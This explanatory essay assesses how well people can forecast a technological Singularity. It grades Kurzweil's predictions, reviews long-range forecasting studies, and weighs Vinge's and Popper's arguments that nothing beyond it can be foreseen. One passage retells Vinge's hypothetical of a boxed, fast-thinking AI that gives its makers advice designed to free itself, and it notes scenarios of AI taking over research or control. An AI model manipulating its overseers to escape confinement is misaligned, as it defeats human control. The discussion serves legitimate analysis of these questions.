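In an exponential trend, such an error matters much less for predicting roughly when something will happen than for predicting how large a quantity will be in a given year. Over forty years, yearly doubling gives a trillion-fold increase, while doubling every sixteen months gives only a billion-fold one. If the slower rate were correct, someone who assumed the faster rate would overestimate the increase by a factor of a thousand. But the trillion-fold increase would still arrive after fifty-three years, only thirteen years later than they predicted.

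### How Kurzweil scored 86 percent

Most of Kurzweil's predictions are about what people would do with their computers, which is harder to check. In his 2010 review he counted 147 predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He rated 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86 percent of the total.

He called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a year or two, which he thought close enough because the book made its predictions by decade. He also read many predictions generously. He had written that most portable computers would not have keyboards, and marked this correct by counting music players and cameras as portable computers. To support his prediction that people would typically have a dozen computers on and around their bodies, he counted the printer on the desk and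 the separate cores inside one processor.

In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong (2013) sought a more independent verdict. He first graded ten randomly chosen predictions himself and found five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one he could not classify. He then divided the book's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. One of them rated all 172. Another group, recruited through a website that gave points for volunteer work, gave harsher ratings.

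In a later exercise, 34 volunteers graded 105 of the same book's statements about 2019 and were harsher still. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, 52 percent of the verdicts were plainly "false" and only 12 percent plainly "true".

| Graders | Year predicted | Statements | True or nearly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
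| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Volunteers from the points website | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

The twenty-year predictions were much less accurate than the ten-year ones, although the two sets had different statements and different graders. Several predictions about virtual reality were rejected by every grader who judged them. One was that telephone calls would have three-dimensional images so convincing that people could not tell whether the caller was in the room. The statement the graders rated most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue.

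None of these percentages measures skill very precisely. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reproduces an earlier self-assessment in which Kurzweil counted only 108 predictions in the same book and rated 102 of them, or 94 percent, entirely or essentially correct. The number of predictions depends on how the grader divides the text. For instance, Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be conventional, which a grader could count as two predictions, one a miss and the other an easy hit.

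Readers of Armstrong's results also pointed out that many of the predictions were not independent. If computers improve as expected, predictions about laptops, telephones and supercomputers may all come true because of one correct guess. Armstrong thought that getting even 30 percent right was far better than chance, because most of the predictions were specific and many were ambitious. When readers asked what the chance rate was, he conceded that there was no decent way to establish one. He called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who was very poor at assessing himself, and the evidence supports both judgements.

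Kurzweil's strongest defence is that a forecast can be late without being wrong. He has bet that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires convincing judges in conversation that it is human. If one first passed in 2033, he would lose the bet, but his forecast would still be much closer than those of critics who expected it to take centuries. This defence is fair when the question is whether something will ever happen.

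Knowing that a forecaster tends to be early helps less with the date of the Singularity, because it doesn't tell us how to correct that date. If Kurzweil's 2005 forecasts are all ten years early, his date of 2045 becomes 2055. If everything takes twice as long as he expected, it becomes 2085.

### What other forecasters achieved

Few long-range forecasts are clear enough to learn much from. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed past attempts to forecast ten or more years ahead. He did this for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know how far it could rely on such forecasts when making grants. Some were precise, including a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. The actual number was about 6.1 billion. Others were too vague to grade, such as a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser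 asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests, or only at chess, would count.

A forecast of trillion-fold intelligence has the same fault, because nobody has said what measurement would confirm it. A forecast that a thousand dollars will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second could be shown to be wrong.

Muehlhauser found that even precise forecasts usually came without probabilities, which makes it hard to judge the forecaster's confidence. Someone who is right half the time was overconfident if they gave each prediction a 90 percent chance, but not if they gave each one 50 percent. The forecasts could also seldom be compared with a simple method, such as extending the existing trend, so a high score might only mean that the questions were easy. The consultancy Arb Research ran into some of these problems in 2022, when it graded several hundred old predictions by the science-fiction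 writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Of the predictions it could settle, a little under half of Asimov's and Clarke's had come true, and about a quarter of Heinlein's. These scores resemble Kurzweil's, but they don't show who had more foresight, because he and the writers were answering different questions.

*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) avoided most of these faults. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 for the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. By 2022 he could check all the answers.

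Tetlock and colleagues scored each forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and other well-educated forecasters 0.057. On borders, specialists averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, so expertise gave no advantage there. Errors grew as people looked further ahead, and they grew two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

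Tetlock and colleagues also compared people with a formula that always gave the true average frequency of change for each period, which nobody could have known in advance. The nuclear specialists still beat the formula over 10 and 25 years, and both groups beat it on borders. Some people can therefore predict something useful 25 years ahead, even when they spend only about a minute on each country.

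The study was small, though, and Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately made the forecasting easier by choosing things that change slowly, during a fairly calm period of history. Technology after a Singularity would change extremely fast.

### Dates for thinking machines

Two early forecasts of the Singularity gave dates that have passed without a superintelligence. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not be built within the twentieth century, and Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Good claimed only that such a machine was more likely than not, and one miss is weak evidence against a probability slightly above one half. Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and that range has not yet ended.

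Optimism about AI is older than either forecast. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) discusses five cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers thought that ten scientists could make a significant advance in a single summer.

Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 finding that AI experts and other people gave indistinguishable dates for the arrival of AI came from a mistake in building and reading a spreadsheet. Grace (2016) identified the mistake in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, and both researchers agreed with her. The correction removes this evidence that experts knew no more than anyone else, but it doesn't show that their dates were accurate.

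More recent forecasts have often been too low. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament that brought together specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records on short-range questions. The specialists were more worried about long-run threats from AI, and after four months of discussion neither side had changed the other's mind much.

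The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament in 2022, later checked the questions that had come due. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Both groups had also thought it unlikely that AI would score as high as it did on three standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and reading. The same rapid progress in language models lay behind all four results, so they are not independent failures. They still show that both specialists and people with proven forecasting skill can underestimate AI progress only three years ahead.

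Forecasts that expect progress too soon are just as easy to find. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, described AI taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence by the end of 2027. Early in 2026, they graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the forecast pace. Like Kurzweil with his thousand-dollar computer, they predicted the direction correctly but got the speed wrong. They were more willing than he was to report a poor result.

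Careful people have recently been wrong in both directions, so we can't improve a forecast of AI just by adding or subtracting a few years. The errors may depend on what is being forecast. One reader of Armstrong's results noticed that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but done much better on software, including speech recognition and machine translation. The recent surprises in AI have also been in what programs can do, while the price of computing has fallen more slowly than Kurzweil expected.

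### Does the record apply after the Singularity?

All the graded forecasts concern a world in which people do the research, build the factories and decide what to buy. Nobody has checked a forecast about a world run by superintelligence, because none has existed. The record is therefore useful for judging a trillion-fold forecast only if there is some reason to think the old patterns will continue.

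Kurzweil argues that engineers have always used the latest technology to create the next, so the historical curve already includes the effect of better tools. For example, engineers have used computers to design chips for decades. On this view, AI that designs better AI is a further step in a process more than a century old, and the trend should continue, as it did when transistors replaced vacuum tubes.

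But people took part in every earlier step, and their numbers and speed of thought set its pace. If machines take over the research, growth might become much faster, or it might soon run into a shortage of experiments or electricity. Anyone who extends the old curve is assuming that these changes will cancel out. Kurzweil's gas is a useful comparison here too, because the law that relates a gas's pressure to its temperature works very well until the gas gets cold enough to turn into a liquid. The molecules are the same, but they now hold together, and someone who knew only that law could not have predicted the temperature at which this happens, however much data they had on the warm gas.

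A long run of accurate forecasts in normal times is weak evidence of how well someone can predict an event that would end normal times. Tetlock and colleagues give an example. In 1997 their nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear war within ten years at 5 percent on average, while the other forecasters put it at 13 percent. No war came, so the specialists scored better. Had one broken out, their average error would have been 0.85, against 0.73 for the others.

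The record is more useful for the years before machines take over research, when people still do most of the work. For that period, it supports forecasts that computing will keep improving, with errors of a decade or so in the date. It gives much less support to detailed predictions of how people will live. Kurzweil was roughly right about the growth of computing, but he wrongly expected people to wear displays that project images into their eyes and to prefer virtual meetings to real ones. He was forecasting only twenty years ahead, for a world still run by people with familiar tastes.

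## Why do some hold that nothing can be foreseen beyond the Singularity?

The unpredictability thesis holds that nobody can know anything beforehand about the world after the Singularity. If it were true, it would not help a forecaster with a poor record to allow for larger errors, stick to things that change slowly, or stop giving dates. Vernor Vinge gave the best-known version of the thesis. Karl Popper's work on history supplies a second argument, which someone could accept without expecting a Singularity.

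### Vinge and the opaque wall

Vinge (1993) called the Singularity a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". People built those models from a record in which human minds made every discovery and plan. Once more intelligent minds drive progress, that condition no longer holds, and forecasts that depend on it fail. Vinge said he had only analogies for what would happen a month or two after the event, and the one he gave was the rise of humankind.

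Vinge thought that some machines more capable than people could be predicted. He called a human-equivalent mind on a faster clock "weakly superhuman", and he forecast quite confidently what one would do if its makers locked it up. If it thought a million times faster than they did, it would live through a year in about half a minute of their time, and within a few such years it would think of helpful advice that would incidentally set it free. "Strong superhumanity" would involve a different kind of mind. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even after a thousand years of living at high speed, so he thought that imagining a very fast person would tell us little about a strongly superhuman mind. His argument therefore depends on the new minds differing in quality, and most of it would not apply to a trillion-fold increase in speed alone.

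The phrase "opaque wall" comes from a passage by Vinge about science-fiction writers, of whom he was one. He wrote that they had once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now found that their most careful extrapolations ran into the unknowable much sooner. The difficulty was real, but a story needs particular people, conversations and events, which are the first things to become unpredictable. A novelist in 1900 could have forecast that a larger share of people would live in cities in 2000, but could not have described a day in an office that year.

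The weakest step in Vinge's argument is the inference that all prediction will fail because old models will. A model of how shoppers or voters behave may well be useless in a world run by superintelligence, but a calculation of the Sun's energy output doesn't depend on who the most intelligent agents are. Vinge himself guessed that minds after the Singularity would exchange information far faster than speech allows, copy and merge parts of themselves, and use systems of roughly human ability as components.

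In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, thirteen people commented on the idea at Hanson's invitation in 1998. Vinge replied that they most often criticized his claim that what follows the Singularity is unknowable, whereas earlier audiences had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a person. He restated the claim more mildly, saying that superhuman intelligence would bring kinds of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He still felt drawn to the strong version but admitted he had no "killer argument" for it.

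Vinge also explained why he had come to find a more moderate view plausible. Most activity in a human mind is unconscious, and the same might be true of a superhuman mind. The part that made the final decisions might be no deeper than a person, but it would have extraordinarily good intuition because a vast unconscious system sorted information for it. If so, people could imagine such a mind fairly well.

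During two weeks of email discussion among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he also ranked the likely outcomes, rating a very sudden takeoff as the most probable, followed by no Singularity at all because programmers would never learn to manage complexity. In his reply to the critics, he had suggested watching how people built large systems. He would bet on failure if they kept to conventional software engineering, but thought the Singularity was probably on its way if they turned to less predictable, more biological methods. Developers now train their leading AI systems on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, which is close to the second approach.

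These forecasts are about the approach to the Singularity, so Vinge could make them and still believe that nothing can be foreseen beyond it. But "less understandable" is a matter of degree, so it allows for partial knowledge of what comes afterwards.

### Popper's argument about future knowledge

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued against the belief that history follows laws that let people predict its future course. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that no scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow. So none can predict the course of history, as far as new knowledge influences it.

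Popper meant the second premise as a point of logic. Anyone who could say today exactly what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have made the discovery. In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre imagines someone in the Stone Age predicting the invention of the wheel. When a listener asks what a wheel is, the forecaster describes one and thereby invents it. Popper thought that no person, machine or society of predictors working together could predict its own future results. If he was right, a superintelligence could not foresee its own discoveries either.

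The argument still allows some kinds of prediction. One can predict that people will find the answer to a question without knowing the answer oneself. In 1990, the planners of the Human Genome Project expected to have the sequence of human DNA within fifteen years, though nobody could have written it down at the time. They essentially had it in thirteen. One can also predict an invention in outline. In a 1914 novel, H. G. Wells described atomic bombs that airmen threw from aeroplanes by hand and that went on exploding for days. He could not have explained how to build one, and most of his details were wrong.

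Popper's conclusion also doesn't rule out predicting things that new knowledge doesn't affect. Astronomers can predict that a total solar eclipse will cross the United States on 12 August 2045, the year Kurzweil gives for the Singularity. Discoveries about the Moon's orbit are unlikely to change that, unless someone learns how to move the Moon and chooses to do so. The physicist David Deutsch takes this further in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), arguing that nobody can predict the Sun's distant future without assuming something about the future of knowledge, because our descendants might choose to alter the Sun.

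As a civilisation becomes more capable, more of its world depends on what it knows and wants, so Popper's argument has more force after a Singularity than before one. Weather, disease and human lifespan are partly independent of human knowledge today, but superintelligence might bring all of them under control. It could not change the laws of nature or the theorems of mathematics.

Kurzweil's forecast avoids the logical point, because he predicts how much computing a dollar will buy, not how the computers will work. But he relies on future inventions arriving on time. Popper warned in the same book against treating a trend as a law, since a trend lasts only while the conditions behind it do. His example was population growth, which might continue for thousands of years and then change within a decade. The world's population growth rate peaked in the 1960s and has since more than halved.

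Popper's argument applied as much in 1457 as in 1957, so it is not specific to the Singularity. It implies that the more people discover over a period, the harder it is to foresee what the world will be like at the end of it. If machines made a thousand years' worth of discoveries in one year, someone forecasting a year ahead would be in much the same position as a scholar in 1026 trying to describe 2026. That scholar would not have predicted antibiotics, aircraft or televised elections, but he could have predicted correctly that people would still grow grain, quarrel over land and die.

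### Seven bottlenecks and a boundary at a thousand

Loosemore and Goertzel think an intelligence explosion is very likely, but that people can say nothing sensible about one as large as Kurzweil forecasts. Their argument starts once somebody has built an AI that understands its own design and is good enough to work in an AI research laboratory. They define an explosion as a rise from that level to 100 or 1,000 times the human level. They answer seven objections, the first six of which cover the futurist Anders Sandberg's list of possible bottlenecks.

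| Proposed bottleneck | Loosemore and Goertzel's answer |
|---|---|
| Economic growth and investment | Governments and companies would pay for such an AI whatever the state of the economy, for profit and from fear of rivals |
| Slow experiments | More and better researchers would find faster ways to get the same information |
| Complicated software | The AI could leave its software alone and design faster hardware |
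| Scarce hardware | A need for supercomputers would slow only the early stages, because prices would fall and owners could then copy the AI |
| Bandwidth | Most research divides into separate tasks, and signals inside one machine can be far faster than those between neurons |
| Delays from the speed of light | Signals in the brain are so slow that electronics could speed them up at least a thousand-fold first |
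| A need for quantum computers | Nobody has evidence that human intelligence requires them, and engineers are already developing them |

Loosemore and Goertzel's answer on experiments is the most interesting, because it doesn't depend on knowing how fast experiments could ultimately be. People who run laboratories complain that good researchers are scarce and expensive, but seldom that the physical processes they study are too slow. If experiments were already as fast as possible, laboratories must have run out of affordable researchers and possible improvements in technique at the same time. Loosemore and Goertzel find that coincidence implausible, and expect that extra researchers would discover quicker methods. This is a good reason to think experiments could be faster, but it doesn't show how much faster. The argument is also weaker for AI research than for other fields, because AI researchers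 may already be short of computing power for their experiments.

Several of the other answers explicitly cover only a limited range. Loosemore and Goertzel claim that bandwidth leaves room for several orders of magnitude of increase, and that the speed of light leaves room for the first few. If better software proves too difficult, they rely instead on a thousand-fold increase in clock speed. In all, they argue for about ten of the forty doublings in a trillion-fold increase.

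They do not extend these answers to the other thirty doublings. They write that if someone insists a real explosion must multiply intelligence by a million or a trillion, "no amount of analysis, at this stage, could yield sensible conclusions". They see an irreducible uncertainty even below that level, because so many factors interact that an unnoticed one might start the explosion or hold it back. They recommend waiting until the explosion is well under way before trying to predict anything beyond a thousand-fold increase.

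This claim is weaker than the unpredictability thesis because it is about what people can work out now. One reason to put the boundary at a thousand is that they have little evidence beyond about that point. They know that electronic signals are much faster than neural ones, but they have no similar fact about minds that think more deeply. Signal speed alone, however, would support a figure larger than a thousand. Signals in the brain's long-distance fibres travel at very roughly 10 metres a second, so light is about thirty million times faster. A machine the size of a brain could therefore run millions of times faster than a brain before the speed of light caused it worse delays than a brain has.

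By the same arithmetic, a machine that ran a trillion times faster than a brain, with delays no worse, would also have to be about 33,000 times narrower, which is smaller than a red blood cell. A solid block of that size has around ten trillion atoms, while a brain, by Kurzweil's figure, has a hundred trillion connections. A single brain-like mind could therefore hardly be a trillion times faster than a person. The estimate is rough and does not apply to machines organised in some other way, but it is a sensible conclusion about a trillion-fold increase, as are the limits on heat and energy. Loosemore and Goertzel's claim is easier to defend if they mean that nobody can yet say whether an intelligence explosion would get that far, or what the world would be like if it did.

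Their other reason for stopping at a thousand is that human concepts would no longer apply beyond that point. They don't explain why this would happen at a thousand rather than at ten or a million, and their own picture of a thousand-fold world, in which a thousand years of science arrive in one year, is easy enough to understand. The boundary is best treated as a decision about how far to trust the argument, and it should move as evidence comes in, which their phrase "at this stage" allows for.

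In the world they describe, though, if people waited until the explosion began, a forecast that took them a month to prepare would be about eighty years out of date when they finished it. Anyone who wanted to use a forecast to influence the outcome would need at least a rough one beforehand.

### A wall or a fog

The computer scientist Nick Szabo doubts that an unforeseeable future is anything new. He argues that if a singularity is a point past which people cannot predict, then the stock market is a constant singularity, and so is most of the weather. He adds that great changes in how people live have surprised them before. Few people in the 1440s could have pictured a society in which most adults could read, yet the change came without any break in history that deserved a special name.

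Szabo is right that unpredictability is common, but people can still know a lot about the unpredictable systems in his examples. Investors can't say whether shares will rise tomorrow, yet they know from long records of the same market that a 2 percent fall is much more likely than a 20 percent fall. Nobody has a record of a world run by superintelligence, so the comparison doesn't show that forecasters would have even this statistical knowledge of one.

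Replying to Vinge in 1998, Hanson argued that our view of the future fades into the usual "fog of possibilities" rather than ending at a sharp horizon. He accepted that new kinds of mind might thicken this fog, but he did not accept that people are to future minds as goldfish are to people, since people can reason in general terms about many kinds of minds.

After reading Vinge's answer, Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". He thought their real disagreement was about timing. Most thoughtful people would admit that they can hardly imagine what their descendants might achieve after trying to improve their technology for a billion years. Vinge expected changes of that size within a few years of the first superhuman machines, and Hanson did not think Vinge had argued adequately for such speed.

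This explains how our ability to foresee the same future could seem to end abruptly to one person and fade gradually to another. Suppose that people can foresee the broad effects of about thirty years of progress at today's rate. If progress becomes a thousand times faster, thirty years' worth takes eleven days. Foresight then seems to end abruptly on the calendar when progress speeds up, but measured by the amount of change, it fades as gradually as before. The first day after the speed-up is no harder to foresee than the next three years are now.

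The difference between a wall and a fog also matters in practice, because a wall hides everything behind it equally, while a fog would leave some things predictable much further ahead than others. The speed of light is an obvious candidate for something that would stay predictable, whereas fashions would become unpredictable almost at once.

In the email discussion, Hal Finney, a programmer, argued that a creature can correctly predict some of what a more intelligent one will do without understanding it at all. Butterflies flee from large animals, including people, who sometimes really are trying to catch them. Lice and cockroaches have long benefited from living with people. Evolution has given these insects a crude model of the world that works for the few things they need from it, and Finney thought people might likewise predict some simple features of superhuman behaviour. However, the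 insects' models improved over countless generations as bad ones died out, and people may have to get theirs right the first time.

### What would follow if nothing could be known

Bostrom pointed out that if the unpredictability thesis is true, nobody has a reason to try to make the Singularity go well, because nobody can anticipate how present actions will affect the world after it. Funding careful research would be as sensible as funding reckless research, as far as that later world is concerned. Someone who accepts the thesis could still have a reason to delay the Singularity, because the years before it would still be predictable.

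A claim can be true even if its consequences are unwelcome, so Bostrom's point is more effective against people who accept the thesis and still give advice, as Vinge did in 1993. Vinge compared the Singularity to an avalanche and wrote that people were free to set the initial conditions so that it happened in a less harmful way. He conceded that the right nudge might be hard to identify. But anyone who thinks the right nudge exists and might be found believes that present actions have at least partly foreseeable effects on the world after the Singularity.

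Even a little foresight gives people a reason to act. If one action makes a good outcome 51 percent likely and another makes it 49 percent likely, the first is better, even though anyone who predicted the outcome would be wrong about half the time. People would have no reason to try to influence the outcome only if no available action were even slightly more promising than any other, and Vinge's argument about old models comes nowhere near showing that.

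The physicist Michael Nielsen, another of the thirteen who commented in 1998, suggested that an event is somewhat predictable whenever people have grounds for giving its possible outcomes unequal probabilities. A defender might reply that all outcomes after the Singularity should get equal probabilities, but those probabilities depend on how the outcomes are listed. If the list is "people survive" and "people die out", survival gets one half. If someone splits survival into "people survive and govern themselves" and "people survive under the machines' control", each of the three outcomes gets one third, and survival gets two thirds. Someone who knew nothing would have no reason to prefer either list, and so could not assign even equal probabilities without relying on an opinion.

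Sandberg complained that people often ended discussions by announcing that nothing could be predicted about the world after the Singularity, much as a believer might appeal to the will of God. He had separated three meanings of the word: a change into something beyond the human, the point at which progress begins to slow, and a date past which events become too strange to predict. He considered the first the most dangerous because it seemed so overwhelming that people gave up thinking. Hanson shared this complaint and asked Vinge to rebuke admirers who told others not to analyse the subject. Vinge answered that he enjoyed speculating about superhuman minds himself, and that if the change came slowly, doing so would be "a matter of life and death".

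The thesis that nothing can be foreseen beyond the Singularity could be true even if it makes people lazy. But usually the only way to find out whether a question has an answer is to try to answer it. People who keep trying waste some effort if the thesis is true, but if they stop and it is false, they may lose their one chance to influence what happens. Trying can also mislead people, because a detailed forecast can make them confident without making them right.

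### Reasoning about black holes from outside

In the *Epilogue*, Kurzweil admits that people find it hard to see past the Singularity, and he compares it to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary that light inside cannot cross to escape. But physicists have reached conclusions about black holes without having been inside one. He thinks human thought is powerful enough to gain meaningful insights into the Singularity in the same way.

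Vinge had the centre of the black hole in mind. He said in 1998 that he had borrowed "singularity" from general relativity to describe a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated one. The centre of a black hole is such a place. The horizon is different, because according to general relativity an astronaut falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing unusual when crossing it. So the analogy favours Kurzweil only if the Singularity resembles the horizon, and he and Vinge disagree about that.

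In the email discussion, Vinge also considered the ordinary meaning of "horizon", a line that recedes as the traveller approaches. He agreed that a person who became more than human along the way might see the change that way. He still preferred "singularity", partly because he doubted that the traveller would remain the same person. He wrote that a child has grown from an embryo, but it would be odd to describe this as the embryo moving towards its horizon.

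Physicists can reason about black holes because they have a law they first tested elsewhere. The early tests of general relativity, which used Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight, concerned the weak gravity near the Sun. By the usual measure, gravity at the horizon of a black hole is about 240,000 times stronger than at the Sun's surface, but the law still held up well. In 2015 detectors in the United States picked up gravitational waves from two merging black holes, and the signal had the form the theory predicted. In 2019 astronomers published an image of the glowing gas around a giant black hole, and the dark patch in the middle was about the size they had expected.

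This part of the analogy supports Kurzweil most, because it shows that people can reason correctly across five orders of magnitude into conditions that nobody has visited. But these observations all concern the outside of black holes. No one outside the horizon can check a prediction about the inside, and at the centre the equations give infinite values, which most physicists take as a sign that the theory has failed. Physicists even dispute whether the crossing is smooth. In 2012 four of them argued that, if some widely held assumptions are correct, anyone falling into an old black hole would burn up at the horizon.

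Black holes are also unusually simple. In general relativity, an undisturbed black hole is fully described by its mass, spin and electric charge, and two with the same values are identical from outside, whatever fell into them. Describing a civilisation would take an enormous amount of information, and small differences in what its members wanted might lead to very different worlds.

The analogy works only if some law can play the part of general relativity. That law would have to apply both before and after the Singularity, and people would have to be able to test it beforehand. The laws of physics meet both conditions, but they only rule out some outcomes. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is more directly about technology, but nobody can test beforehand whether it would still hold once machines did the research.

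Natural selection may be a better candidate. Wherever things copy themselves with variations and compete for limited resources, the variants that copy themselves best become more common. Biologists have confirmed this in organisms as different as bacteria and birds, and the principle does not depend on human minds. In 1998 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky went further than Vinge and denied that even this principle would survive. He argued that superintelligent design would override evolution, and he doubted that there would still be separate agents with conflicting goals or limited resources. The principle would predict nothing about a world controlled by a single system that allowed no competitors. A forecaster would therefore need to know whether the Singularity would leave many agents in competition or only one in control before using the principle, and could not work that out from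 natural selection itself.

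## Could people understand minds far beyond their own?

People can often predict something without understanding it, or the reverse. Babylonian astronomers used a cycle of about eighteen years to predict eclipses of the Moon without knowing what caused them. Meteorologists know in some detail how hurricanes work but can't predict where one will be in a month. The same is true of minds, as Finney's butterflies show. So the claim that people could never understand a superintelligence needs a separate argument from the claim that they could never predict it.

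### Goldfish, dogs and closed minds

In a 1990s interview reproduced in Kelly's *Singular Visionary* (2010), Vinge said he used the word "singularity" because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are* paraphrases his explanation that minds after the Singularity would be as unknowable to people as human civilisation is to a goldfish. His 2019 interview with Mark Pesce returns to this comparison and discusses what happens when a goldfish tries to talk to a human.

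Researchers in Japan have trained some goldfish to tell Bach from Stravinsky, but no training would teach a goldfish what a concert is, or that somebody composed the music. If people were in the same position with a superintelligence, more time, more facts and a better teacher would not help them understand it.

Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, added that his sped-up dog might do better if someone cleverly rewired its mind first. If so, what a mind can understand would depend mainly on its design, and another design might be as far above the human one as the human one is above the dog's.

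In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to a fact or theory if it can't form the concepts needed to understand it. Monkeys can understand things that rats can't, and people can understand things that monkeys can't. McGinn saw no reason why other minds couldn't understand things that people can't. He thought that some ordinary natural property of the brain explains consciousness, and that people will never understand what it is. That wouldn't make the property itself mysterious, just as electrons aren't mysterious merely because monkeys can't understand them.

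The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that a monkey can't understand even the questions about electrons, whereas people ask about consciousness all the time. That is a difference, but someone can understand a question and still be unable to answer it. There might also be questions that people can't even ask. Nobody could give an example of one, so cognitive closure is hard to refute and equally hard to find evidence for.

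### Is there a threshold above the human one?

In a 1998 reply to Vinge, Hanson questioned whether every mind is a mystery to less intelligent ones. A goldfish apparently can't think abstractly at all, so it understands neither people nor other goldfish. Humans acquired a general language in which they can describe things they have never met, including other kinds of mind. Hanson pointed out that even very stupid computer programs can take in almost anything if someone explains it in enough detail. In his view, how well one mind understands another depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly and how much it knows about minds in general, and people can keep learning more.

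People can reason correctly about things they can't perceive or picture. Nobody can picture a four-dimensional cube, for example, but a student can work out that it has sixteen corners, because each extra dimension doubles the number.

The theory of computing offers some evidence that there may be no second threshold. In the 1930s, mathematicians proposed several very different definitions of what a machine could calculate, and all of them proved equivalent. Given enough time and memory, a machine that passes a fairly low level of complexity can do any calculation possible on any other kind of computer that people know how to build.

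Deutsch goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), arguing that people are "universal explainers" who can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain. Other minds might think faster or remember more, but people could make up the difference with computers, as they already do with pen and paper. Deutsch thinks that if some explanations were forever beyond people, part of the world would be impossible to explain, and he compares believing this to believing in the supernatural. McGinn can reasonably answer that his claim is about human biology, and that a fact people can't understand would still be natural and within reach of a differently built mind.

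The universality of computers doesn't settle this dispute, because a person can carry out a calculation without understanding it. GPT-3, for example, needs roughly 350 billion additions and multiplications to produce one fragment of text. A person who did one every ten seconds without stopping would need about 110,000 years, and would then know the next fragment but not why it followed. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 by imagining a man who uses rules written in English to answer questions in Chinese, a language he doesn't understand.

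Deutsch is talking about finding good explanations rather than following rules, so he needs a further reason to think that people can find them all. A phone is a universal computer, but if it runs only a chess program, it will never come up with a theory of gravity. Likewise, the human brain could be capable of any calculation and still never arrive at certain ideas. Hanson's more modest claim is better supported. People can understand a great deal about very different minds, and we have no evidence of a second threshold, though we might not recognise one if we were below it.

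### Explanations longer than a life

Even if people could understand any explanation in principle, they might not live long enough to read it. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about three billion words in seventy years. That is about 18 gigabytes of plain text, which would fit on a cheap memory stick.

In 2016 the computer scientists Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek produced a 200-terabyte proof that would take about 11,000 lifetimes to read. It concerns sets of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, in which the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third. One can colour each number from 1 to 7,824 red or blue so that no such set is all one colour, but this is impossible once the range extends to 7,825. Their program proved this by splitting the problem into a vast number of cases and ruling them all out.

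People understand the question, the method and the answer, but nobody can say why the limit is 7,825. Deutsch could say that the proof records a search without explaining the result, and that a short explanation may still be found, but there may not be one. Complete tables of seven-piece chess endgames include forced wins that take more than 500 moves, and even grandmasters can see no plan in long stretches of these wins.

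Dividing the work among many readers would sometimes help. In the email discussion by Finney and colleagues, Damien Sullivan argued that companies already make things that no single person fully understands, such as the Boeing 747. He concluded that superhuman minds of a kind have existed for a long time, with human chief executives who base decisions on far more analysis than they could do themselves. Dividing the work succeeds when each part can be summarised for the people working on the others. Short summaries would not be enough if a detail in one part could change the meaning of any other, because 11,000 readers with one part each would have about 60 million pairs of parts to consider.

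Better concepts can also make an explanation shorter. Kurt Gödel observed in 1936 that adding stronger axioms to a mathematical system can make some proofs enormously shorter. A superintelligence might therefore find an idea that reduces a million-page explanation to ten pages, which people might be able to read.

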